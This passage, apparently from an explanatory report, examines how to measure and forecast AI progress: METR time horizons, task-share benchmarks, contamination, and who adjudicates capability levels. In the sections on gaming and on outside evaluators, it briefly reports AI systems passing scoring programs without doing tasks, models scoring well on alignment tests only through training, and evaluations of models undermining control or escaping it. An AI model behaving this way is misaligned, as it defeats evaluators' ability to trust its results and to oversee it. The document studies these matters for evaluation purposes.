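Here t is the human time for the task, and h and β are two numbers that METR estimates separately for each AI system. It picks the pair that makes the observed successes and failures most likely, after giving less weight to tasks that belong to a large family of similar ones. When t equals h, the formula gives one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The other number, β, sets how steeply success falls. To find the 80% horizon, set p to 0.8 and solve for t:

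t = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of just over one hour, which implies a β of about 0.6.

A model can consistently succeed on some tasks near its 50% horizon and consistently fail on others. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

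The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so results on short tasks can change the estimate for long ones. METR tested this by treating Opus 4.6 as if it had passed every task under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled, because a few real failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve and stretched it towards longer tasks. METR (2026) also explains that getting better at very hard tasks can lower the 80% horizon. An AI system could therefore miss a time-horizon threshold that another system had reached, even if it did at least as well on every task.

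### Running out of long tasks

A test is saturated when AI systems do so well on it that their scores no longer distinguish between them. Saturation is easy to see coming on a benchmark with a maximum score of 100%. METR can measure time horizons only as far as its supply of long tasks allows, and only five of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. METR could report only that Claude Mythos Preview's 50% horizon was at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. In May 2026, METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

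The intervals are so wide because METR needs to see an AI system fail to locate the middle of its curve. If the system passes nearly everything, a midpoint of 20 hours fits the results almost as well as a midpoint of 50. This problem already affected the estimate for Opus 4.6. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave its interval as 5.3 to 66 hours and didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, despite working at METR. A month later, Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, suggested that METR's time-horizon chart might soon be obsolete.

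If one person had forecast a 50% horizon of 20 hours for Mythos Preview and another had forecast 50 hours, nobody could say who did better, because METR's result is consistent with both. A question about the 80% horizon could still resolve, because that horizon was only about three hours and METR has more tasks of that length. But whoever wrote the question would have had to foresee this and choose the 80% horizon.

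### Same model, different horizon

METR's original set, from March 2025, had 170 tasks. For version 1.1, released in early 2026, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, often because a description was confusing or the scoring program had errors. It also moved its tests to a different software platform, which made relatively little difference. The number of tasks that take people at least 8 hours rose from 14 to 31, although METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest.

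The table shows what happened to some of the published 50% horizons, in minutes, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (1106 version) | 8.5 (4.0 to 16.1) | 3.6 (1.6 to 7.5) | −57% |
| o3 | 94 (48 to 165) | 121 (74 to 201) | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 (117 to 480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 (170 to 729) | +11% |

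A question on whether GPT-5 had a horizon of at least three hours would have resolved as no under version 1.0 and yes under version 1.1, although the model hadn't changed. Most of the new values fall inside the old intervals, so METR's statistics had allowed for changes of this size, but a yes-or-no question with a three-hour threshold doesn't account for that uncertainty.

The new tasks also changed the apparent speed of progress. Older models' horizons went down and newer models' went up, so the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. For models released since 2024, it fell from 109 days to 89. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and accepts that it's now measuring a slightly different quantity.

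Then METR found a mistake in its own formula. Until March 3, 2026, the calculation included a penalty on steep curves, known as regularisation, which made every curve a bit too shallow. Removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, according to METR, so a 15-hour horizon could have dropped to 12 hours. The correction generally raised 80% horizons.

These problems are smaller than the ones with the AGI-date questions, since anyone can see what METR changed and recalculate the old values. But whoever writes a time-horizon question has to specify the task version, the success rate, the date on which to read the number, and what happens if METR stops publishing that version.

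### The November 2026 update

METR replaced it on November 20, 2026, with a new version, TH2, which has tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones and some that are more open-ended. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' (2026) update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". The new doubling time is 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon grows about tenfold in a year, compared with sevenfold at version 1.1's 131 days and less than fourfold at the original seven months.

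AI systems did worse on tasks that need judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, which its researchers then scored. The staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. But Digg quotes METR as using the phrase "borderline-useful", so the verdict may have been slightly more favourable. In another task, AI systems scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

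The difference probably comes from how companies train their models. In reinforcement learning, a model is rewarded for solving a problem, so training works best where a computer can easily check the answer. That is true of much of programming and mathematics, but not of choosing a research direction. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that progress recently sped up on three measures that mostly cover programming and mathematics. It cautions that progress may not have sped up in the same way where answers are harder to check.

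Forecasting questions resolve most cleanly when they use tasks that a program can mark. But AI companies can also train for those tasks most easily, so progress on them may be faster than progress in general. METR's new tasks cover more of what researchers do, but if a question depends on whether METR's staff find an evaluation design useful, people can disagree about the answer, much as they can about a Turing test.

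### How much depends on the statistics?

METR publishes its data, so other people can check whether a different analysis would give different results. Nguyen and Fithian tested its assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They used item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the people taking a test and the difficulty of its questions at the same time. In their model, each task has a hidden difficulty θ, and the log-odds that AI system j will succeed are

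log(p / (1 − p)) = α_j − βθ

where α_j is higher for more capable systems and β is the same for all of them. A task that takes a person time T has an expected difficulty of f(log₂ T), plus some random variation for the task and its family. METR's method makes f a straight line, while Nguyen and Fithian let it bend as long as it never slopes downwards.

They fitted this to 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. The curve was close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat, so a 20-minute task was barely harder for AI than a 3-minute one. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their model also predicted held-out results better than METR's model did under a range of proper scoring rules. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but equal steps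 on METR's chart don't always represent equal progress. A forecaster who missed by a factor of ten in 2023 may have made a much smaller mistake about AI than one who misses by the same factor now.

The human times are another possible source of error. METR ignores failed human attempts and treats the average successful time as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for the failures raises horizons by 28% to 47%. If METR's testers as a group were too fast or too slow by about as much as individual testers differ from one another, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. But doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

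It's easy to see why doubling times hold up better. Suppose an error multiplies every horizon h by the same factor c. On a logarithmic scale, that adds a constant:

log₂(c × h) = log₂ h + log₂ c

The whole trend line moves up or down, but its slope, which determines the doubling time, stays the same. A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, so with a doubling time of 3.6 months, it changes the date at which AI reaches any given horizon by a little over four months.

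An error that grows with task length would change the slope. For example, METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest testers. The long tasks would then be harder than their times suggest, and horizons would have grown faster than measured. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this and has asked METR for the data.

METR's own analysis suggests that the longest horizons may be too high. When estimates of task length are noisy, the largest ones tend to be overestimates, just as the highest scorers on an exam were probably a bit lucky. METR thinks that 80% of its estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. Correcting for this noise might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. Replacing the logistic curve with other reasonable shapes lowers recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raises some 80% horizons by up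 to 100%. METR thinks the choice of tasks matters more than the noise or the curve.

The doubling time is also much less stable when the measure changes. People, like AI systems, fail long tasks more often than short ones, so *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* measures the longest task on which an AI system is still more reliable than METR's human testers. On that measure, horizons double every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. Both figures come from METR's data, and neither is a mistake, because they measure different things.

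### Choosing the set of tasks

Changing the tasks can change the time horizon more than changing the formula does. *WeirdML Time Horizons* used WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine learning problems, to estimate a 50% horizon of about 38 hours (interval 22 to 62 hours) for Claude Opus 4.6, three times METR's figure. Its estimate for GPT-4 was 24 minutes, while METR's figures for versions of GPT-4 were under 4 minutes. The two sets of tasks give more similar growth rates, with WeirdML horizons doubling about every five months.

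People often use METR's chart to draw conclusions about much more than software. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers and businesspeople sharing screenshots of it to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. Task-share measures address that claim more directly, because they start from the work people do in various occupations.

OpenAI's GDPval, from 2025, covers 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy. Professionals averaging 14 years of experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. For 220 of these tasks, other experts compared a model's work with a professional's without knowing which was which. In the first results, the experts rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than the professional's on 47.6% of the tasks.

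That doesn't mean that AI could do 47.6% of the work. Suppose a model's work is exactly as good as people's, and that graders call a tie in a fraction k of comparisons. The model wins half of the rest, so its rate of wins and ties is

k + (1 − k)/2 = (1 + k)/2

which is 55% if a tenth of the comparisons are ties. A score in the fifties could therefore mean that a typical piece of AI work is about as good as a typical piece of human work. It doesn't show on what share of tasks an employer could use AI without having someone check the result. The grading is also less clean than METR's, since pairs of human graders agreed with each other only about 71% of the time.

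The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in October 2025, comes closer to measuring what share of work AI could take over. It consists of 240 freelance projects, in areas such as architecture, video and game development, that clients had already paid people to do. The median project took a person about 11.5 hours. Evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the human one. The best agent at launch, Manus, met that standard on 2.5% of projects.

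In the autumn of 2025, a forecaster could have defended either 48% or 2.5% as the share of economically valuable tasks that AI could do as well as a professional. Later models have raised both scores. Much of the gap comes from differences between the tasks. GDPval provides the documents needed for a fairly self-contained piece of work, while many of the freelance projects require several kinds of files that have to fit together, including video and 3D models.

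Even with a fixed list of tasks, someone has to decide how much each one counts. If a job has 90 tasks that take an hour each and 10 that take 40 hours each, an AI system that can do all of the short ones and none of the long ones can do 90% of the tasks but only 90 of the 490 hours of work, or about 18%. A forecast that AI will be able to do "half of the job" by 2028 would already be true if every task counted equally, but far from true if tasks were weighted by hours.

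### Gaming, contamination and missing scores

A company may be able to raise its AI system's score without making the system better at much else. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's data had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that mattered most for the best models of 2025. One more success out of 14 raises the pass rate by 7 percentage points. The task topics were public, so a company could train its model on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to influence the result.

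Contamination is a more direct version of the problem, in which test questions or their answers end up in a model's training data. METR keeps about 85% of its tasks private to prevent this. When METR recalculated 50% horizons using only the private tasks, most changed by 5% to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all the difference came from RE-Bench, whose five tasks are all public.

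There is a reasonable innocent explanation for this suspicious-looking result. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 also did very well on other problems that involve optimising a piece of code, which is what RE-Bench mostly tests. METR suspects the result just shows how much a few tasks can affect a horizon. That is almost as much of a problem as cheating would be for a question that asks whether a model has passed 8 hours, because the answer depends on whether five particular tasks count.

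An AI system can also cheat by satisfying the scoring program without doing the task. METR looks for this with keyword searches, language models and manual checks, and several people review the suspicious runs and decide whether to rescore them. Even a pass or fail from an automatic scorer can therefore involve some human judgment.

The best system may also have no score. METR doesn't promise to test every important model, and its page for version 1.1 lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a published horizon. A measurement usually takes at least one or two weeks, so a model that comes out in mid-December could easily miss a deadline at the end of the year. METR also waits until a model is public before publishing its horizon, and companies have stronger models that they haven't released. A question about "the best AI system" will in practice resolve according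 to the best public system that METR has had time to test, so forecasters have to predict METR's schedule as well as AI progress.

### Longer tasks and combined indices

Writing harder tasks would address saturation, but timing people on them is expensive. If four professionals each spend 40 hours on a task, METR has to pay for 160 hours of work to get one task length, and some of the four will probably fail. That expense may be why METR relied on estimates for most of its long tasks in version 1.1. Replacing old tasks also breaks the continuity of the time series unless METR tests old models on the new tasks, and some of those models are no longer available.

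Another approach is to combine many benchmarks, so that new ones can take over as old ones saturate. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this with item-response theory, the method Nguyen and Fithian used, but with whole benchmarks instead of individual tasks. It gives each model m a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope a, and chooses the values that best fit the published scores:

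score of m on b ≈ 1 / (1 + e^(−a_b (C_m − D_b)))

The index can compare models that took different tests. Suppose a 2023 model and a 2025 model both took an easy mathematics test, and the 2025 model and a 2026 model both took a harder one. The 2025 model's two scores show how much harder the second test is, so we can compare the 2023 and 2026 models. The index can continue after any one benchmark saturates, as long as enough models take both the old tests and the new ones.

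However, Nguyen and Fithian point out that the index is harder to interpret than a time horizon. Adding 10 to every C and every D would leave all the predicted scores unchanged, so the values are arbitrary until someone fixes the scale. Epoch AI does this by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It also estimates all the values together, so new results can change the scores of old models. A forecasting question about the index therefore needs to specify when the score will be read, just as a question about time horizons does.

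A gain of 10 points may not mean the same thing everywhere on the scale either. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no measure of AI capability has even steps, as the Celsius scale does, so a small rise in a score can be a huge leap in ability, or the reverse. A question can still resolve, since everyone can agree that a score went from 150 to 160, but it is hard to say how wrong a forecast of 155 was.

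Converting the index back into hours has given results that are hard to reconcile with companies' internal data. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons derived from the index with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own research work. At 80% success, the derived horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of this gap may come from the conversion, since METR didn't measure those horizons itself, and some from staff giving AI impossible tasks. Even so, an error of that size would be five doublings, far more than the 2.3-fold error that might come from METR's human times.

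Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on its index.

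## Who decides that a level has been reached?

Epoch AI's staff judge whether a model's work meets the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Most forecasts about AGI or capability levels need a similar judgment before they can resolve, and the person or group who makes it is the question's adjudicator. An adjudicator might not see the relevant evidence, might gain from one of the answers, or might make a mistake that nobody else has the power to correct. The table compares five kinds of adjudicator.

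| Adjudicator | Case | What it sees | What it stands to gain | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A named person | Nick Bostrom on AGI | mostly public evidence | reputation | nobody |
| A panel majority | the LEAP survey panel on AGI | public evidence, plus what members learn at work | varies, since some members work for AI companies | nobody, though the organisers choose the members |
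| A panel set up by contract | Microsoft and OpenAI on AGI | not public | not public, but its verdict would have moved money between the companies | the two companies, by changing the contract |
| The developer | OpenAI on its risk levels | everything the company knows | a lower level means fewer safeguards before release | its own leadership and board |
| An outside evaluator | METR at Anthropic | what the company shares | continued access, and reputation | nobody on its conclusions, but the company can redact its evidence |

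### A named person

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 avoided defining AGI in one of its questions by asking whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), an influential book on the dangers of advanced AI, would affirm that AGI exists. The answer should be easy to check, but forecasters have to predict Bostrom's judgment as well as technical progress. Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI forecasts with the Forecasting Research Institute, quotes a team that listed "Nick Bostrom Convincing" among the reasons the answer might stay no. Another team used Bostrom's argument that we might be living in a simulation, and added that an AI running the simulation might not let us build AGI.

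The median expert gave a 3% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 85% by 2100, all higher than the superforecasters' figures. The superforecasters gave 75% by 2100, and more than half of that probability falls after 2050. Bostrom will be 77 in 2050 and would be 127 in 2100, so the superforecasters either expected people to live much longer or assumed that someone else would answer in his place.

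Other forecasts give a rough idea of how much forecasters thought Bostrom would require before affirming AGI. Linear interpolation of the superforecasters' answers gives a 50% chance that he would do so by about 2077. Their median date for the system in the tournament's other AGI question, which has to pass four specific tests, was 2060. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave a 13% chance by 2070 of AGI that either fully substitutes for human labour at low cost or transforms the world as profoundly, compared with an interpolated 42% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by then. So they seem to have expected Bostrom to require more than the four tests, but to affirm AGI long before AI could replace all human workers. The comparison is loose, because only about 30 superforecasters answered the Bostrom question, while 78 answered the later survey, which didn't reward accuracy.

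### A majority of a panel

Asking several hundred people makes the result less dependent on one person's views. The Forecasting Research Institute does this in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the standing panel cited at the start of the first section. The panel's AGI question resolves as yes if more than half of the panellists agree, before 2100, that a system meets the institute's definition. Experts and superforecasters both gave this an 80% chance, with a median year of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

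If each panellist will say that AGI exists once AI passes their own threshold, a majority will agree when AI passes the middle panellist's threshold. The definition should bring these thresholds closer together, but probably no one will test an AI system on every task in every office occupation. Panellists will have to extrapolate from what they've read and from their own field, so an economist and a programmer could reach different conclusions about the same system.

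The middle panellist's bar also depends on who is on the panel. In late 2025 the panel had 339 experts: 119 in AI policy, 76 in computer science, 76 in industry and 68 in economics. Twenty of those in industry worked for five leading AI companies. The institute planned to run the panel until 2028, so a vote in 2050 would need a new panel, probably with many new members.

The institute has itself misreported the answers to a question about what panellists will say. The panel's first survey, in 2025, described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and does years of research in days or weeks. The institute asked respondents what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario as the closest to reality in December 2030. The average expert's answer was 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress. The institute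 first reported these figures as the probabilities that the scenarios would happen.

Readers raised two objections in November 2025. The closest of three scenarios may still describe what happened poorly, so choosing "rapid" doesn't mean that its details came true. More seriously, respondents had predicted shares of a vote, and a predicted share isn't a probability. If a polling model predicts that a candidate will get 55% of the vote, the candidate's chance of winning may be far above 55%.

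Let P(w) be a forecaster's probability that the world will be in state w in 2030, and s(w) the share of panellists who would then choose "rapid". The expected share is

E[s] = Σ P(w) × s(w)

This expected share equals the probability of rapid progress only if the panel is always unanimous and right, so that s(w) is 1 in a rapid world and 0 in every other. One forecaster might give a rapid world a 23% chance and expect the panel to be unanimous and right either way. Another might be certain that progress will be moderate, but expect 23% of panellists to call it rapid anyway. Both have an expected share of 23%, although the second sees no chance of rapid progress.

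The institute corrected the report, which now describes the numbers as shares of panellists. Its AGI question avoids this mistake because respondents give the probability of a majority.

### A panel set up by contract

Forecasters can usually tolerate some vagueness, but for Microsoft and OpenAI, billions of dollars depended on what counts as AGI. Under their original partnership, Microsoft's licence covered only technology from before AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached it. OpenAI could therefore have ended its largest investor's access to new technology by declaring that it had reached AGI. The Information reported in 2024 that the companies had also agreed on a financial standard, under which AGI meant systems capable of earning about $100 billion in profits. Accountants could more or less determine whether a system met that standard, but profit measures a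 business more than the abilities of its AI. A very capable system might never earn that much if competitors kept prices low.

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would have access to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would run to 2032 whether or not the panel had verified AGI. The announcement didn't name the panellists or give the standard they would apply.

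The panel could act only if OpenAI declared that it had achieved AGI. A forecasting question about whether the panel would verify AGI by 2030 would have had a clear answer, but a "no" could have meant that AI fell short, that the panel was strict, or that OpenAI made no declaration because its lawyers advised against it.

The companies changed the terms again in April 2026. OpenAI's payments now continue until 2030, up to a total cap, regardless of technological progress, so a declaration of AGI would no longer affect them. Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence to models and products until 2032. Greg Brockman could therefore welcome an audience to "the AGI era" that September without starting a dispute over revenue. Both companies could afford to hire any experts they liked to judge whether AGI had been reached, but they preferred to tie the payments to a calendar date.

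### The developer itself

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy for deciding how dangerous its models are and what precautions they need. The April 2025 version covers three categories of risk: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. Each category has two levels. At "High", a model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and at "Critical" it could open up new ones.

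OpenAI staff test a model and write a report on its capabilities. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the report and recommends a level and any safeguards the model needs. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, which the board can reverse. These people can see more of the evidence, including unreleased models and failed experiments, than any outsider can. They also know that a High rating requires stronger safeguards before release, which could delay a product or make it less useful.

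Some of the levels are hard to apply even with all the evidence. For self-improvement, a model is High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. One test for Critical is easier to measure. It is met if AI has, for several months, cut the time for a generation of model improvement to a fifth of what it was in 2024. But someone still has to decide what counts as a generation.

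In July 2025 OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High for biology while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence that the agent met the definition. That is sensible if the aim is to prevent harm, since waiting for proof could be dangerous. But it means that the forecasting questions "Will a model reach High?" and "Will OpenAI treat a model as High?" can have different answers, and only the answer to the second is public.

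OpenAI can also rewrite the categories. The first version of the framework, from December 2023, had four levels, from Low to Critical, and four categories, including persuasion and model autonomy. OpenAI had rated some of its models Medium for persuasion. In the 2025 version, it dropped Low and Medium, replaced autonomy with self-improvement, and stopped tracking persuasion, though its models had not become less persuasive. Forecasts of OpenAI's persuasion rating for the end of 2025 could no longer be scored, because nobody was publishing that rating.

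A question writer can prepare for this by specifying that the question will be annulled, that the last published rating will count, or that a named judge will apply the old criteria. Using a judge keeps the question open, but the judge will have much less evidence than OpenAI has.

### An outside evaluator

Outside evaluators can see a company's private evidence and have no product to sell, but the company decides what they see and has some say in what they publish. In 2025, METR reviewed OpenAI's risk tests for an open-weight model and asked for clearer thresholds. OpenAI had METR remove a reference to an unpublished draft from its discussion of that request.

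Anthropic's older terms gave the company even more control. Writing for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the company's August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, without seeing any other internal evidence. Anthropic could redact any part of their review or veto it, but it redacted nothing. The reviewers made small changes in response to Anthropic's comments and kept all their conclusions.

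On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it was giving a six-member METR team employee-like access. Anthropic can't veto the team's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. The company also said it expects evaluators to have expertise in how evaluations can go wrong, hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially.

Three weeks later, METR published a larger piece of work, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing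 data. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the team still didn't have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been removed, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much is missing, but they can't check whether METR drew the right conclusions from it.

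Liam Byrne, who chairs a committee of the British House of Commons, asked Anthropic for the full text of the redacted report. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on December 4 because the redacted material could help other AI developers move faster. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify and called this a trade-off. Byrne (2026) replied the same day that commercial secrecy justifies withholding material from the public but not from a committee that would keep it confidential, and asked for a copy on those terms by December 11.

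The access does make some disagreements visible. Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, which METR read, Anthropic called it plausible that the factor was already above 2. METR also thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed one of the company's early warning thresholds by July, according to its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). A forecasting question about that threshold would need to specify whose judgment counts.

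OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 16, announced agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The assessors can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The agreements also include procedures for disputes, conflict-of-interest disclosures and cool-off periods. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months with limited access. The team will look for signs that models try to undermine their own alignment or control, or that of their successors. Apollo insisted on the right to explain publicly what it could and couldn't do. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment tests.

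OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it falls short of the promise, but considers the assessors credible and their investigations valuable. Six weeks may be enough to judge a set of tests, but probably not to declare that no model in the company has reached a given level, which would require looking at all of them.

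Even good access doesn't make an evaluator independent. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR can't restrain a company that can end the arrangement whenever it likes. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably require METR to recuse itself. METR's disagreement with Anthropic over the early warning threshold suggests that these ties don't stop it from criticising the company. But METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, so the disagreement was a fairly mild test of its independence.

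Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, a problem that better contracts can't solve. A model may score well on an alignment benchmark only because its training taught it to do well on such tests. An evaluator who "verifies" a company's safety is therefore giving a personal judgment, which others can't examine if the evidence is secret.

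### Do levels need less judgment than AGI?

Suppose that two honest judges place the same AI system 5 points apart on a 100-point scale of ability. If the only bar is AGI, they will disagree about whether AI has passed it during 5 points of progress. If there are nine evenly spaced bars, they will disagree near each one, for a total of 45 points of progress, but each time about only one of the nine steps. With N bars that matter equally and judges who are δ points apart, the total disagreement, weighted by how much is at stake, is

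N × δ × (1/N) = δ

The number of bars cancels out. Adding levels divides the same disagreement into smaller pieces, and only a smaller δ reduces it.

Agreeing on the tasks and the scoring before anyone knows the results makes δ smaller. METR's time horizons require many judgments, but METR makes most of them in advance, applies them to every model and publishes enough for others to recalculate the results. The High rating for biology is a named level, and two experts could disagree about it as much as about AGI. Graded forecasts therefore need less judgment than a date for AGI when they predict measured quantities, but this is much less true when they predict named levels.

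Small disagreements can still matter less when the question is graded. Suppose a panel's median estimate of the share of professional tasks AI can do rises from 89% to 91%. LEAP's definition sets the cut-off at 90%, so the answer to whether AGI exists could change from no to yes. A graded question about the share would resolve only two points higher, and a forecaster who said 90% would be off by one point in either case.

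It is easier to check how reliable judges are when they decide many small questions. OpenAI could measure how often its GDPval graders agreed with each other because they graded many pieces of work. If a panel makes only one decision, to declare that AGI has arrived, nobody can estimate from it how often such panels are wrong.

### Disputes and resolution councils

Forecasting platforms have dealt with disputed answers for years. On Metaculus, staff resolve questions. They can call a question ambiguous if the facts are unclear, annul it if the wording is flawed, or change a resolution they later find was wrong. On Manifold, the person who wrote the question usually resolves it and may also have bet on it, although moderators can step in.

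A vote on whether a forecast has come true can give the wrong answer, particularly when the voters have money on the outcome. On Polymarket, a cryptocurrency betting site, users can challenge a proposed answer by putting up money. If the dispute continues, it goes to a vote among holders of a separate digital token, who may have bet on the outcome themselves. In March 2025, a market on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States that month resolved as yes, although there was no agreement. Polymarket accepted that the result contradicted its own clarification of the rules, but it didn't refund the losers.

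A resolution council is a person or group chosen to answer questions that no published source can settle. Metaculus' rules allow one when resolving an important question as ambiguous would waste it. A 2023 list of AI questions, commissioned by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, proposes using councils much more widely. Many of its questions ask for "the resolution council's best estimate" of a quantity, such as the computing power behind the largest training run or the share of labour that AI and other technology has automated.

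To measure that last share, the council would take all the hours people worked in 2023 and ask how many fewer hours it would take to produce the same kinds of output in a later year. If work that took 100 hours in 2023 takes 40 in 2035, technology has automated 60% of it. Ordering screens at McDonald's count as replacing waiters, even though a waiter might be more attentive. The writers expected that settling such a question might need a small research project.

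A council has an advantage over the Bostrom question because it can publish its method in advance and build precedents that forecasters can study. It could also give a number with a margin of error where the evidence doesn't support a yes or a no. But the writers saw that a council doesn't help much if its members know no more than the forecasters, as with their question about how much catastrophic risk would come from a training run of a given size. Members with METR's level of access to a company would know more, but under the terms METR had for its November assessment, the company could remove most of their reasons before publication.

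## How accurate have graded forecasts been?

Only a few of the graded forecasts that have come due so far have had disputed outcomes, so most can be checked for accuracy. The record starts with the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which had 169 participants. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The resolved questions covered AI and other subjects, from nuclear weapons to green technology.

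### Three years ahead

Three of the AI questions were about scores on the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension questions about long passages). A fourth was about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups assigned to the actual outcomes.

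| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score achieved | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score achieved | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score achieved | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected much slower progress. If we treat each row as a yes-or-no question that resolved yes, the superforecasters' average log score is 2.60 and the experts' is 1.55, where lower is better. Guessing 50% every time would have scored 0.69.

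The forecasters weren't sceptical about technology in general. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, but the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Both groups also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually captured.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters didn't beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

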